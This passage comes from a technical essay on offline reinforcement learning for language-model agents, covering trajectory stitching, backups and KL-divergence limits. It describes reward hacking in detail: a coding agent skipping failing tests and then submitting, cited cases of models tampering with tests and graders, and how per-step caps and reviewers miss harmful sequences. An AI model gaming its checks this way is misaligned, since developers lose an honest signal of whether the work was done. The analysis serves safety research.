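| Car Dealer | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 |

The maze result matches what stitching would produce. Every observation includes the agent's position and the goal's, so two routes that cross at a square produce the same text there. Only 11% of the 1,240 logged runs reached the goal, and runs that started near it were far more likely to do so. An agent starting far away could follow the early moves of a failed run to a square it shares with a successful run, then follow the successful run to the goal.

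The score alone doesn't prove that ILQL stitched trajectories together. ILQL uses backups and also favours the best continuations, while the Monte Carlo learner does neither. A capable model may also be able to navigate the maze without relying much on the logged data. GPT-4, given only a few examples in its prompt, scored 78.2 in the same maze, more than the Monte Carlo learner.

In the three conversation tasks, the Monte Carlo learner did better than ILQL. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that backups are harder to scale to complex language. Another possible reason is that two conversations seldom reach a state that is recognisably the same, so backups can add errors while offering few useful joins. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

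### Why poor data is not enough

Abdulhai and colleagues state that all five games test trajectory stitching, because the games' logs include suboptimal play. But a learner can improve on suboptimal play without joining parts of different trajectories, as the agent that always attempts a repair does in the coding example. The logs in LMRL Gym also contain near-optimal play, so a learner may only need to pick out good sequences that are already there.

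The endgame results show that bad moves in a dataset reveal little about whether stitching will help. The dataset is suboptimal by design, yet the Monte Carlo learner scored slightly higher than ILQL. Either the task offers few useful joins between trajectories or ILQL failed to find them, and we cannot tell which from the scores.

A test that isolates stitching needs a log that contains every step of the desired sequence but no single run that completes it, like the logs Ghugare and colleagues built for their mazes. An equivalent log for Text-Nav would include runs that fetch an object and runs that carry it to its destination, but exclude any run that does both.

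### Values stored as token probabilities

ILQL's value heads start with random weights, so the model has to learn values from scratch even though pretraining has taught it which words are plausible. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, removed the heads and stored the values in the model's own token probabilities, written p below. For each logged token, training sets a target

w = r + γ · max over a′ of [ p(a′ | h′) / π₀(a′ | h′) ]

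and spreads the remaining 1 − w over the rest of the vocabulary. The total reward must not exceed 1, so that w can serve as a probability. If the agents in the log wrote a token 20% of the time and its value is 0.9, p comes to about 0.18. Dividing by 0.2 recovers the value for the next backup.

When the agent runs, it chooses tokens in proportion to π₀ · exp(p/λ), without that division. Hong and colleagues prove that, for all but negligible values, p lies between the token's true value and that value multiplied by its logged probability. A valuable token that is rare in the logged data may therefore gain very little probability. In effect, this adds a second per-step limit to the one the reference policy already imposes.

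Hong and colleagues trained the vision-language model LLaVA-1.6 on 10,000 logged attempts in the simulated household ALFWorld. Q-SFT completed 19% of the cleaning tasks and 18% of the cooling tasks, while plain imitation completed none of either. ILQL did worse than plain imitation on four of the six task types. Since Q-SFT and ILQL both use backups, the difference must come from something else, such as better use of pretraining. Hong and colleagues cite stitching as an advantage of their method over filtered imitation and return-conditioned learning. But they did not test a Monte Carlo version, so their experiments cannot show how much backups contributed, let alone how much joins did.

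### Shopping on an emulated phone

The clearest evidence that backups help a larger agent comes from *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which trained agents to operate an Android phone. The agent sees a screenshot, then taps a point or types text. The shopping tasks used real websites, and the log held 1,296 attempts by an earlier agent that succeeded 25% of the time.

The researchers first taught LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen. They then froze the model and trained a small value network on top of it with backups. Without the first stage, the network's values hardly depended on the action. Finally, for each logged screen, they drew 16 candidate actions from an imitation policy and trained the agent to copy the one with the highest value, provided that value was above the screen's estimated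 average.

| Method | Success on shopping tasks |
|---|---|
| Logged agent | 25.0% |
| Digi-Q with Monte Carlo values | 37.5% |
| Filtered imitation | 43.8% |
| Digi-Q with backups | 58.0% |

The two versions of Digi-Q differ only in how they train the value network, so the gap of about 20 points comes from backups. The method's pseudocode finishes training this network before updating the agent. The values therefore reflect how the starting policy would continue, and the agent gets only one round of improvement. One round can be enough to stitch sessions together when good continuations are common, as in the coding example.

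The design also allows different sessions to produce the same input to the value network. Bai and colleagues formally define the state as the full history, but the network receives only the task, the current and previous screenshots, and the previous action. If two attempts at a task reach the same search page from the same previous screen by the same action, the network receives the same input for both, regardless of what happened earlier.

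Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the Monte Carlo estimates. The outcome of one session is a poor guide to whether a particular tap was sensible, and a backup reduces the noise by using what the network has learned from many sessions. Reducing the noise would help even if every successful sequence were already in the log. The experiment isolates the effect of backups, but it can't separate the benefit of less noisy values from the benefit of new combinations of steps.

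The divergence measurements for Digi-Q are also relevant to per-step limits, because they show that two agents can stay about equally close to the logged actions, token by token, and behave very differently. Digi-Q's average KL divergence from those actions was 3.28 per token. An agent trained from the same values with implicit Q-learning's weighting had a divergence of 2.84 but succeeded only 19.4% of the time.

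### An unsteady lead in a web shop

Verma and colleagues compared Monte Carlo learning and ILQL on larger language models, using the full conversation history as the state. In WebShop, the agent's score is the share of a customer's requirements that its chosen product meets. GPT-4 produced the 2,000 logged sessions. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where the small log has about a tenth as many examples:

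| Training data | Monte Carlo | ILQL |
|---|---|---|
| Small log | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Full log | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Small log and weighted synthetic sessions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Full log and weighted synthetic sessions | 0.45 | 0.36 |

ILQL leads only in the first row. Verma and colleagues also trained Qwen-3.5-9B on WebShop and GPT-2 on two of the LMRL Gym conversations, which gives seven comparisons for each way of using the data. ILQL scored higher than Monte Carlo learning in five of them when trained on the log alone, but Monte Carlo learning scored higher in six when weighted synthetic sessions were added. Each score comes from only 64 test runs and some of the differences are small, but backups have no general advantage here. This result is also consistent with the difficulty of joining full histories.

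Synthetic sessions create new sequences in a separate way. Each starts with the first two steps of a logged session, and a language model then writes both the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Because these responses are invented, the new sequences don't meet the strict definition of stitching. A second network learns how much weight to give each session, based on which weights improve training on a small set of real validation tasks.

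Without the weighting, the synthetic sessions lowered ILQL's score in five of the seven comparisons. A wrong response in one synthetic session may have raised the value of actions elsewhere, because backups spread its effect to similar histories. Verma and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the Monte Carlo scores also fell in three comparisons.

### Summaries that let sessions meet

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that never reads its full history. The same language model serves as three policies, each with different inputs. The first chooses a subtask, such as finding a mug. The second chooses individual actions, and the third updates a short written summary of progress after each action. The action policy sees only the current subtask, the summary and the latest observation.

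The model first learns to imitate expert sessions that another model, DeepSeek, has divided into subtasks and annotated with summaries. It then trains offline on a mixture of those sessions and new ones that it collected after the imitation training. The three policies have separate value networks, which are trained with Bellman backups and expectile regression, as in ILQL, but estimate the value of whole outputs instead of individual tokens.

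Two sessions can be joined wherever their subtask, summary and observation match. The action policy is rewarded for finishing the current subtask, so its values connect steps within that subtask. The policy that chooses subtasks receives the environment's reward, and its values can connect longer stretches of different sessions.

With Llama-3-8B, this agent succeeded on 97.8% of ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar settings, compared with 75.4% for GLIDER, an earlier hierarchical method that also trains offline. Much of the lead does not depend on values, since Zhen and colleagues report that their imitation stage alone outperformed the earlier methods. But removing the offline reinforcement learning stage lowered the scores on unfamiliar tasks in the science simulator ScienceWorld. An expectile setting of 0.9 worked better than lower ones, which suggests that favouring the better continuations helped.

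Neither comparison isolates the effect of stitching, because the reinforcement learning stage adds new sessions and reward information as well as backups, and Zhen and colleagues include no Monte Carlo version. A useful test would keep the same summaries and data and change only how the value networks learn.

### Counting new sequences

These six studies of language agents show that backups help in some tasks, and several of the designs make stitching possible. But none of them reports, among its main results, how many of the agent's successful sequences were absent from the log, so how often the agents stitched remains unmeasured.

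The maze plots in *QHyer* come closer to a direct check for stitching. They colour each region by the policy that collected its data, and one successful path runs through three colours.

A similar check for the phone agent would record each session as a list of screens and actions, then look for successful sequences that meet the strict definition of stitching. The search would be small, with 1,296 sessions of at most twenty steps. The main difficulty would be deciding when two screens count as the same, because advertisements and prices change.

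For conversations, the researcher would have to ignore the exact wording and compare tool calls and their effects, such as which records the agent read and whether it issued a refund.

Researchers would still need to compare the count with the count for agents trained on the same log without backups. This comparison matters more as models improve, because a stronger model can produce more of these sequences from its general knowledge.

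## How improbable a sequence of permitted actions can be

A sequence missing from the log may be one the behaviour policy produces once in a thousand sessions, or one it would never produce. A per-step limit may or may not rule out the impossible sequences, depending on what the state contains. How improbable the remaining sequences can be depends mostly on how many steps the agent takes.

### Absent from the log or impossible

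Suppose the state is the full history h, and the trained policy π never takes an action that the behaviour policy β would never take after that history. The probability that π produces a trajectory τ is

P(τ | π) = product over steps t of P(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ | hₜ)

If π can produce τ, every factor in this product is above zero. By the rule, every β(aₜ | hₜ) is then above zero too. The environment responds to both policies in the same way, so P(τ | β) is also above zero. The behaviour policy could therefore produce any sequence of permitted actions.

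The argument still works when several operators produced the log, provided each handled whole sessions alone. P(τ | β) is then a weighted average of the operators' probabilities for τ, so it can be above zero only if at least one operator's probability is above zero. Under this rule, a coding agent that has skipped a test can submit its work only if one operator might have both skipped the test and submitted the work.

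A sequence of permitted actions can be missing from a finite log by chance or because it is very improbable. If the behaviour policy produces a sequence with probability 0.1% per session, a log of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of lacking it. If a sequence is absent from such a log, its probability per session could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The guarantee is weak for long tasks, even if strict support is replaced with a rule that the behaviour policy must take each action at least 5% of the time. The probability that the policy would make twenty such choices in a row is then only guaranteed to be at least 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. A sequence that unlikely is possible but would never be observed in practice.

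Grouping histories removes even this guarantee. In the coding example, a limit that depends only on S permits skipping a test and then submitting, even if the behaviour policy would never do both. The guarantee also requires knowing β itself, and a language model used in its place gives every action a nonzero probability.

### Ratios multiply

A more useful measure than possibility is how much more often the trained agent produces a sequence than the behaviour policy does. The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel:

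P(τ | π) / P(τ | β) = product over steps t of π(aₜ | hₜ) / β(aₜ | hₜ)

If the trained agent is 1.5 times as likely as the behaviour policy to take each action in a twenty-step trajectory, it is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely to complete the trajectory. For example, a behaviour policy that takes the required action 63.1% of the time at each step completes the sequence in one session out of 10,000, while an agent that takes it 94.6% of the time completes the sequence in 33% of sessions. Someone reviewing the agent's actions one at a time would see only the behaviour policy's most common choice at each step.

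Capping the ratio at every step limits how much more likely any event can become. With a cap of 1.5, the limit for a twenty-step session is about 3,300 times. Lowering that limit to ten times would require a cap of 1.12, or 1.012 for a 200-step session. Caps this low leave little room to improve any single choice.

The ratios can grow much only for actions that the behaviour policy was not already very likely to take. An action it takes 90% of the time can become at most 1.11 times as likely, so a sequence of twenty such actions can become at most 8.2 times as likely.

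GRPO and similar online methods restrict the probability ratio for each token, but they compare the current model with the one that generated the latest batch of attempts. Each new batch restarts the comparison from the updated model, so over a whole training run the ratio to the original model can grow much larger than the limit used within a batch.

### Divergences add

Taking logarithms turns the product of ratios into a sum. Averaging that sum over the trajectories that the trained policy produces gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

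KL between whole trajectories = sum over steps t of expected KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ β(· | hₜ) )

Under this rule, an agent that stays within 0.1 nats at every step can diverge by up to 5 nats over fifty steps. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) uses the rule to analyse a player who repeatedly chooses between slot machines. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to the tokens within a single action.

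The expectation is taken over histories that the trained agent reaches. Offline training can measure divergence only on logged histories, so the measurements may omit what the agent does after a join.

A total in nats is hard to interpret, but Garivier and colleagues prove a result that converts it into a probability. Choose any event that either happens in a session or doesn't, such as the agent altering the tests. Let q be its probability under the behaviour policy and p its probability under the trained one. Then

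p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln[ (1 − p) / (1 − q) ] ≤ KL between whole trajectories

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coin flips. The inequality holds because recording only whether the event happened discards information, which can't make two policies easier to tell apart.

Take an event with q = 0.0001. In a single step with a limit of 0.1 nats, the highest possible p is about 0.0226, because

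0.02255 × ln(225.5) + 0.97745 × ln(0.97745 / 0.9999) = 0.1222 − 0.0222 = 0.100

Over fifty such steps the total is 5 nats, and the highest possible p is about 0.615:

0.615 × ln(6,150) + 0.385 × ln(0.385 / 0.9999) = 5.365 − 0.367 = 4.998

| Steps at 0.1 nats each | Total divergence | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 nats | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1 nat | 15.5% |
| 20 | 2 nats | 28.2% |
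| 50 | 5 nats | 61.5% |
| 93 | 9.3 nats | 100% |

Making the event certain takes ln(1/q) nats, which is 9.2 here, so the bound stops restricting anything at 93 steps. Rarer events are only slightly safer, because ln(1/q) grows slowly as q shrinks. With 5 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can still rise to 41%.

These figures are upper bounds, and how close an agent can get to them depends on the event. Suppose the agent could alter the tests at any of fifty steps, and the behaviour policy does so with a probability of two in a million at each step, or about 0.0001 per session. A limit of 0.1 nats per step lets the agent raise the per-step probability to 1.29%, which means it alters the tests in 48% of sessions.

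If only one step offers the opportunity and earlier actions don't affect it, however, a strict cap of 0.1 nats at that step limits the probability to 2.3%, regardless of session length. A budget of 5 nats for the whole session would be worse here, because the agent could use all of it on that step and reach 61.5%. Per-step caps are therefore good at preventing a single bad action but poor at preventing harm that the agent can approach gradually or attempt many times.

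Very small limits also add up when the steps are tokens. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers a reply of 4,096 tokens with a divergence of 0.0001 nats at each token. That divergence at a single token could raise the probability of the event from 0.01% to 0.027%, and over the whole reply it could raise the probability to 7.3%.

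A small total doesn't guarantee ordinary behaviour in every situation, because KL divergence is an average. Li and colleagues construct two policies that differ by one nat in a single context and agree everywhere else. As that context becomes rarer, the total approaches zero, but the difference within the context stays at one nat. Kwa and colleagues approximate the KL divergence needed to make a rare event happen a small share α of the time as α · ln(α/q), where q is the event's original probability. By this formula, raising a one-in-a-million event to 1% requires only 0.09 nats.

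### What a fixed total budget costs

A fixed budget for the whole session would stop the allowance from growing with the number of steps, but the inequality applies to every event, including success at the task.

To keep the event that starts with a probability of 0.0001 below 1%, a developer must limit the budget for the whole session to 0.036 nats. An agent that starts with a 50% success rate can then reach at most 63%.

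A larger budget is enough for short tasks but not for long ones. Imagine a task that the agent completes only by choosing correctly at every step, where the reference policy chooses correctly 80% of the time. With a total budget of 5 nats, the highest possible success rates are as follows:

| Steps | Success of the reference policy | Highest possible success with 5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2% | 100% |
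| 50 | 0.0014% | 51% |
| 100 | 2 in 10¹⁰ | 25% |
| 200 | 4 in 10²⁰ | 12% |

The same 5 nats would allow the event with a probability of 0.0001 to happen in 61.5% of sessions. KL divergence measures only how improbable the agent's behaviour was under the reference policy, and a hundred steps of competent behaviour can be far more improbable than a harmful shortcut. The example is harsh because it allows no recovery from mistakes. If the reference policy could correct them, it would succeed more often, and the agent would need less of the budget.

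Another way to picture a budget is as a number of attempts. Running the reference policy n times and keeping the best result produces a divergence usually given as

ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

A budget of 5 nats corresponds to an n of about 400. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be much smaller than this formula suggests, so 5 nats may allow more attempts. But even thousands of attempts would help little on the hundred-step task, where the reference policy succeeds twice in ten billion sessions.

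*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest average reward possible at a given divergence on two single-reply tasks, safety and summarisation. Keeping the best of n replies came close to this limit, but GRPO and PPO, a related online method, remained well below it. Part of the reward lost under a divergence budget is therefore due to training methods that use the budget inefficiently. Better methods could recover some of that loss, but they would not raise the ceilings in the table.

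Experiments with penalties on each token also find drawbacks. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that such a penalty preserved a model's factual accuracy and calibration, but that the model improved less on mathematics problems than one trained without it. In *ARMOR* (2026), a heavy penalty kept training stable only by holding the model so close to its reference that it could not explore. The paper also observes that the penalty does little to stop a model from concentrating on a few shortcuts if the reference model already produces them. Neither experiment tests a fixed total for a long session.

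One compromise makes the allowance at each step depend on how much the agent has already used. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a uniform cap lets a policy use its full allowance at every token. Their method sets stricter caps early in a reply, where a change affects everything that follows, and tightens them further once the reply has drifted. It had the best average scores of the methods they compared on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

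That result suggests that tracking accumulated drift doesn't have to make a model less capable. But Mao and colleagues measure drift from the model that generated the latest batch, not from a fixed reference. They also cap the running average of drift, so the total drift they allow still grows with the length of the reply.

### Better trajectories without better steps

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an agent's behavior can change a great deal over a whole trajectory while its individual actions remain ordinary. They trained the open model Qwen3-4B online with GRPO, then compared it with the original model, one action at a time.

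The comparison used two tasks in which the quality of a single action can be measured. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and the researchers could calculate the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent writes a program and revises it over several turns, and the researchers scored each version by the share of unit tests it passed. They collected equal numbers of states from each model's trajectories, drew 16 actions from each model in every state, and compared the average quality of the two models' actions.

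| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model's actions were better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, directly after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Trained model's success when continuing from an error | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Original model's success when continuing from an error | 38.6% | 22.9% |

In most states, the trained model's next action was no better than the original's. Yet with eight attempts per task and the full number of turns, it solved 59.0% of the DeepCoder-MT tasks, up from 48.3%, and 72.4% of the FrozenLake tasks, up from 61.6%. When the agent had only a quarter of the turns, training made it slightly worse on both. Much of what it had learned was how to recover and continue, which requires more turns. The researchers created the errors by making a bad move or damaging the program, so they may differ from the agent's own mistakes.

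Step quality doesn't always stagnate this way. When Zhu and colleagues used a training method that also credits individual actions, the model chose better single moves in FrozenLake.

On the computer-terminal tasks, surprise under the original model, summed over the tokens of an action, was 12.20 nats for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the original's. The difference of 1.95 nats means that the original model gave the trained model's typical action about one-seventh the probability of its own, which is a small gap for a command many tokens long. The log-ratios for whole successful trajectories were much further apart, at about 228 and 26.

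The training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001. Even if the penalty were summed over a whole trajectory, a divergence of 228 nats would subtract only 0.23 points, while a successful trajectory receives a reward of 1.

The result shows that online training can combine plausible actions into trajectories that the original model would rarely produce, but it does not show offline stitching. The ratios are calculated the same way however an agent learned, but nobody has shown that backups over a log of conversations produce ratios this large.

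### What the log-ratio can and cannot prove

Similar surprise at each step does not guarantee similar behaviour. Suppose an original model chooses between two equally likely actions at each of twenty steps, and a trained model always chooses the first. Every action has a probability of one half under the original model, whichever model chose it, so the average surprise is identical. But the trained model is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as the original to produce the sequence made up of only first actions.

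The ratio measures how strongly the trained model prefers this sequence, and that preference may be harmless. A large ratio does not make a trajectory strange, because every other sequence of twenty choices is just as improbable under the original model.

If the ratio is large, the original model was very unlikely to produce the trajectory. Some trajectories are at least eᶜ times as likely under the trained model as under the original. The trained model's probabilities for all of these add up to at most 1, so the original model's add up to at most e⁻ᶜ. For a log-ratio of 228, that limit is about one in 10⁹⁹, so ordinary sampling from the original model would essentially never produce any trajectory with a ratio that large.

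By the same reasoning, a log-ratio of 26 or more should occur at most once in about 200 billion ordinary runs of the original model. Yet 26 was the average for that model's own successes, and selecting successes can't explain this unless the original model almost never succeeded. The sampling method probably explains it. Zhu and colleagues ran both models with settings that favour tokens that are already likely, and training seems to have made many of the same tokens more likely. Part of the 228 may therefore arise because training made the original model's usual choices even more likely, as in the two-action example.

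The trajectory figure includes written reasoning, so a new habit of phrasing could also add many nats without changing any commands. Length is a less serious concern, because the gap between the two models was still 185.9 nats when Zhu and colleagues paired trajectories from the same task whose lengths differed by at most 10%.

On BFCL, a test of tool calling, the gap between paired trajectories was 805.8 nats. Trajectories there have at most 24 turns, so the gap averages at least about 34 nats per turn. If every turn used a tool that the original model would choose one time in 400, that would account for only about 6 nats per turn. The arguments of the tool calls could account for some of the rest, but much of it probably comes from reasoning text.

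A developer worried about a particular sequence could avoid the problem of wording by counting what the agent does, whatever text it writes along the way. For example, the developer could run the original and trained models on the same tasks and compare how often each skips a failing test and then submits its work. If the original model never does this in 3,000 runs, its rate is probably below 0.1%. A trained model that does it in a third of its runs would then be more than 300 times as likely to do it.

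## How a stitched trajectory can exploit a reward

An improbable sequence does no harm if it is a good one. For stitching to cause reward hacking, four premises have to hold together:

1. Some sequence of logged steps, which no single session contains, scores better on the proxy reward than the honest alternatives but fails the real aim.
2. Each action in it passes the per-step limit.
3. The learner groups states in a way that lets value flow across the join.
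4. Nothing in the reward or the training method penalises the combination.

### The premises in the coding log

The skipped-test example meets all four conditions. An agent that skips the failing test and then submits always scores 1 and leaves the fault in the code, while an honest repair scores 0.5 on average. Skipping and submitting are each common in the states where they occur, so a 5% threshold permits both. The learner treats S as one state however the agent reached it, the test suite ignores skipped tests, and the threshold applies to each action separately.

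*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) defines a reward-hacking update as one that raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected intended reward. The stitched policy fits this definition. In sessions that start with the failing test, it raises the average score from 0.4 to 1. If every repair that passes the suite is genuine, it also cuts the share of sessions with a working repair from 40% to zero.

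In the usual account of reward hacking, described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score stops tracking quality. In the coding log, by contrast, every step is common, 600 sessions support the reward for submitting, and only the combination of steps is new.

The conditions for such exploits exist in practice. *The Verification Horizon* notes that tests for coding agents typically examine only the final state of the code, so they cannot show how the agent got there. Its review of attempts by the model Qwen-Turbo found that 3.7% tampered with tests, of which 47% passed, and 8.3% tampered with the evaluation program, of which 41% passed. The overall pass rate was 60%, so a learner that averages the results of whole sessions would tend to avoid tampering. A learner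 that uses backups could instead value tampering by the best continuation logged from the resulting state, even if that continuation came from another session. Nobody has checked whether those attempts contain such continuations.

Rewards for customer service tasks can also miss violations. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 read the full transcripts of three models on τ-bench, a test with simulated airline and retail customers. Between 27% and 78% of the scored successes contained a violation, such as a false statement about company policy. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 sessions with a perfect score on τ-bench's successor, although many violations were minor, such as sending text and a tool call in the same message.

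The grouping of states is also working as intended. The Bellman backup finds harmful joins the same way it finds useful ones, by comparing only their scores.

A training method could penalise the combination by evaluating more than single actions. For each new transition, the method of Opryshko and colleagues forecasts the policies that would result from training with and without it. It scores both with its current reward and value models and rejects the transition if including it lowers the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated-robot tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward.

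The method needs initial data without hacking transitions, so that its models can learn what the task normally rewards. No single transition in the coding log is a hack, but models trained on the log would still assign a value of 1 to submitting from S. Learning from a skip would therefore raise the forecast score, and the method would accept the skip.

### What the log must already contain

One objection is that an offline learner learns only from logged rewards. If rewards arrive only at the end of a session, backups can propagate only scores that logged sessions received, so a stitched exploit must end in a segment that has already scored well. If no logged agent crashed the grader and received full marks, strict stitching cannot produce that exploit.

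This excludes many exploits that agents find by practising, because an offline learner cannot experiment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and a planted way to obtain the hidden word. The three models reported in detail often needed several games to discover the loophole. Once a model had used the loophole, it almost always used it again.

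The restriction is weaker than it looks, however, because the high-scoring ending need not have been an exploit in its original session. The 600 agents that submitted from S had skipped nothing. A reviewer who searched the coding log for cheating would find none in its 1,000 sessions, but the learner could still find the exploit. Logs can also contain ways to cheat that earlier agents discovered by trial and error.

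Value learning may be too weak on complex text to find a join that exploits the reward, since backups did worse than Monte Carlo learning in LMRL Gym's conversations. But this weakness would also prevent useful joins, so developers have a reason to fix it. It is also less likely to prevent exploits by agents that work with files and databases, where states recur more often than in conversations.

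### Whether pessimism protects the agent

Pessimism about rare actions might keep an agent from harmful sequences even when the reward favours them. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested how far this protection goes by training agents on deliberately wrong rewards. It replaced the true reward with zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or its own negative. The study trained about 16,000 agents using five offline algorithms, including implicit Q-learning.

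A simulated hopping robot is supposed to move forward quickly without falling. On several datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards did much better than both the behaviour policy and plain imitation. In a few cases, they outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

Li and colleagues explain this as a survival instinct. Because pessimism gives a low value to anything that leads outside the data, the learner in effect solves a constrained problem:

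maximise the expected total of the given reward, while never reaching a state and action that the log lacks

The constraint covers the long term, so the agent also avoids familiar actions that would later lead to states the data doesn't cover. Recordings of the hopping robot stop when it falls, so the robot has to stay upright to remain within the data for long. In most of these datasets, longer runs also scored better.

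The theorem requires enough pessimism and a property called positive data bias, which means that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward must also do well on the true one. Without this bias, the protection against wrong rewards disappears. For example, every recording of a running robot called HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs, so length doesn't indicate quality. Agents trained on these recordings with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy or an imitator. When the data mixed mediocre and expert runs, performance got worse as the reward moved further from the true one.

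The coding log also lacks this bias. Skipping the test and submitting from S both occur in the data, so the stitched policy satisfies the constraint and gets the highest possible test score without fixing the fault.

Pessimism could still help if the log had few examples of one of the steps. One method that Li and colleagues use subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action with n examples. With a constant of 1, the two options in F are worth

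skip, then submit: 1 − 1/√80 − 1/√600 = 0.85

repair: 0.5 − 1/√320 = 0.44

Skipping still looks better, and only a constant above about 5.2 would reverse the order. If the log contained only three skips, a constant of 1 would be enough, because it would lower the value of skipping to 0.38. With four skips, the value would be 0.46 and the agent would still choose to skip. This form of pessimism therefore protects against joins that depend on very rare steps, but not against joins between common ones.

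Like strict support, pessimism helps more if the state is the full history, because submitting after one's own skip then lies outside the data.

Li and colleagues also tested a simple safety filter. They deleted every logged transition that carried a safety cost, then trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting agents did about as well as the best specialised methods, except on a group of tasks that involved moving in circles. The filter works when the danger lies in individual transitions. It would delete nothing from the coding log unless someone had decided that skipping a test was unsafe in itself.

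They also warn that more diverse data can make an agent more sensitive to a poor reward, because it gives the agent more ways to stay within the data. Diverse logs also offer more useful joins, as they did for the factory scheduler trained on random schedules. A developer who collects them to encourage stitching therefore depends more on an accurate reward.

### Real and phantom exploits

A stitched exploit is real if the agent receives the high proxy score that training predicted when it runs, and a phantom if it doesn't. The skipped test is a real exploit because the suite does pass. Phantoms can arise when the value network is inaccurate, or when the learner treats states as the same even though the grader distinguishes them. They can also arise when an artificial segment links states that the agent cannot move between, a flaw that Yu and colleagues set out to avoid.

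Suppose the developer replaces the test suite with a grader that reads the whole session and gives 0 to any agent that skips a failing test and then submits. Regrading the log before training changes no scores, because no logged session contains that sequence. If the learner groups states as before, the backups still value skipping at 1. The trained agent skips the test and submits, as it did under the test suite, but now scores 0 instead of 1.

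The fault stays in the code either way, but a phantom exploit is easier to catch than a real one. When the developer runs the agent and grades its new sessions, a phantom exploit scores 0 where training predicted 1. With a real exploit, the score matches the prediction, so the agent appears to have learned the task.

Online training routinely grades new sequences. *The Verification Horizon* describes a case in which developers filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour over whole trajectories. Afterwards, across three sets of programming tasks, the share that the agent solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. A developer who trains offline and only regrades the log cannot get this benefit for sequences that the log lacks.

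The developer can instead add to the state whatever information the grader uses. One extra entry recording whether this agent skipped a test is enough. With that entry, as with a full history, strict backups no longer favour the skip.

### Step rewards, final tests and transcript graders

The type of reward affects whether a stitched sequence earns what the backups predict:

| Type of reward | What a stitched sequence earns | Resulting exploit |
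|---|---|---|
| Points for each step, depending on the current state and action | The sum of the rewards logged for its steps | Real |
| A test of the final state | The score logged for its last step | Real, if the learner's state includes everything the test reads |
| A judgement of the whole transcript | Unknown until somebody grades it | Phantom, if the grader objects to the combination |

When each step earns points, a stitched sequence can score higher than the best logged session because it can collect rewards from several sessions. This can't happen when the only reward comes from a final test. A stitched sequence can also repeat steps. In a grid world that Opryshko and colleagues built, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but it earns five points each time it presses a faulty cell. Suppose some logged agents pressed the cell once and moved on, while others approached it from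 where those agents ended up. The log then contains every step of an endless loop, even though no agent ever went round it.

Transcript graders are harder for an offline learner to use. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from logs that contain one score for each trajectory instead of a reward for each step. If that score is the sum of hidden step rewards, the learner needs moderately more data. Their learner finds step rewards whose sums match the scores, then uses backups. For a task of H steps, the number of trajectories it needs grows with H⁴, while the best known lower bound for learners that see every step reward grows with H³. Comparisons between pairs of trajectories work almost as well as numerical scores.

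Other scores can require far more data. Ren and Xie consider a task of H steps in which each step either succeeds or fails, and the trajectory scores 1 only if every step succeeds. They prove that an offline learner may need a number of trajectories that grows as 2^H, even if every action has a predictable result and the log covers the best policy well. In their hardest case with twenty steps, the learner needs at least about 262,000 trajectories to bring the expected shortfall below one eighth. Nearly all trajectories fail, and the learner can't tell which step caused a failure.

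In the coding log, whether the learner finds the exploit depends on how it models scores. Suppose it treats each score as a sum of step rewards between 0 and 1. The sessions in which an agent skipped the test and handed over scored 0, so both of those steps must be worth 0. Submitting from S must be worth 1, so the stitched sequence is also worth 1.

If the learner instead assumes that a session succeeds only when every step does, a score of 0 means that the skip or the handover failed, but doesn't show which. A pessimistic learner like those Ren and Xie analyse adopts an unfavourable explanation that fits the scores, so it would treat the skip as a failure and avoid it. For the same reason, it would also avoid harmless steps that appear only in failed sessions, which are the steps stitching is supposed to recover.

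Ren and Xie also identify a class of transcript scores for which backups work. The score from each step onwards must have the form

a(u) · v + b(u), with a(u) between 0 and 1

where u is the reward for the step and v is the score of everything after it. Sums and all-or-nothing scores both have this form. Because a(u) is never negative, a better continuation can never lower the total.

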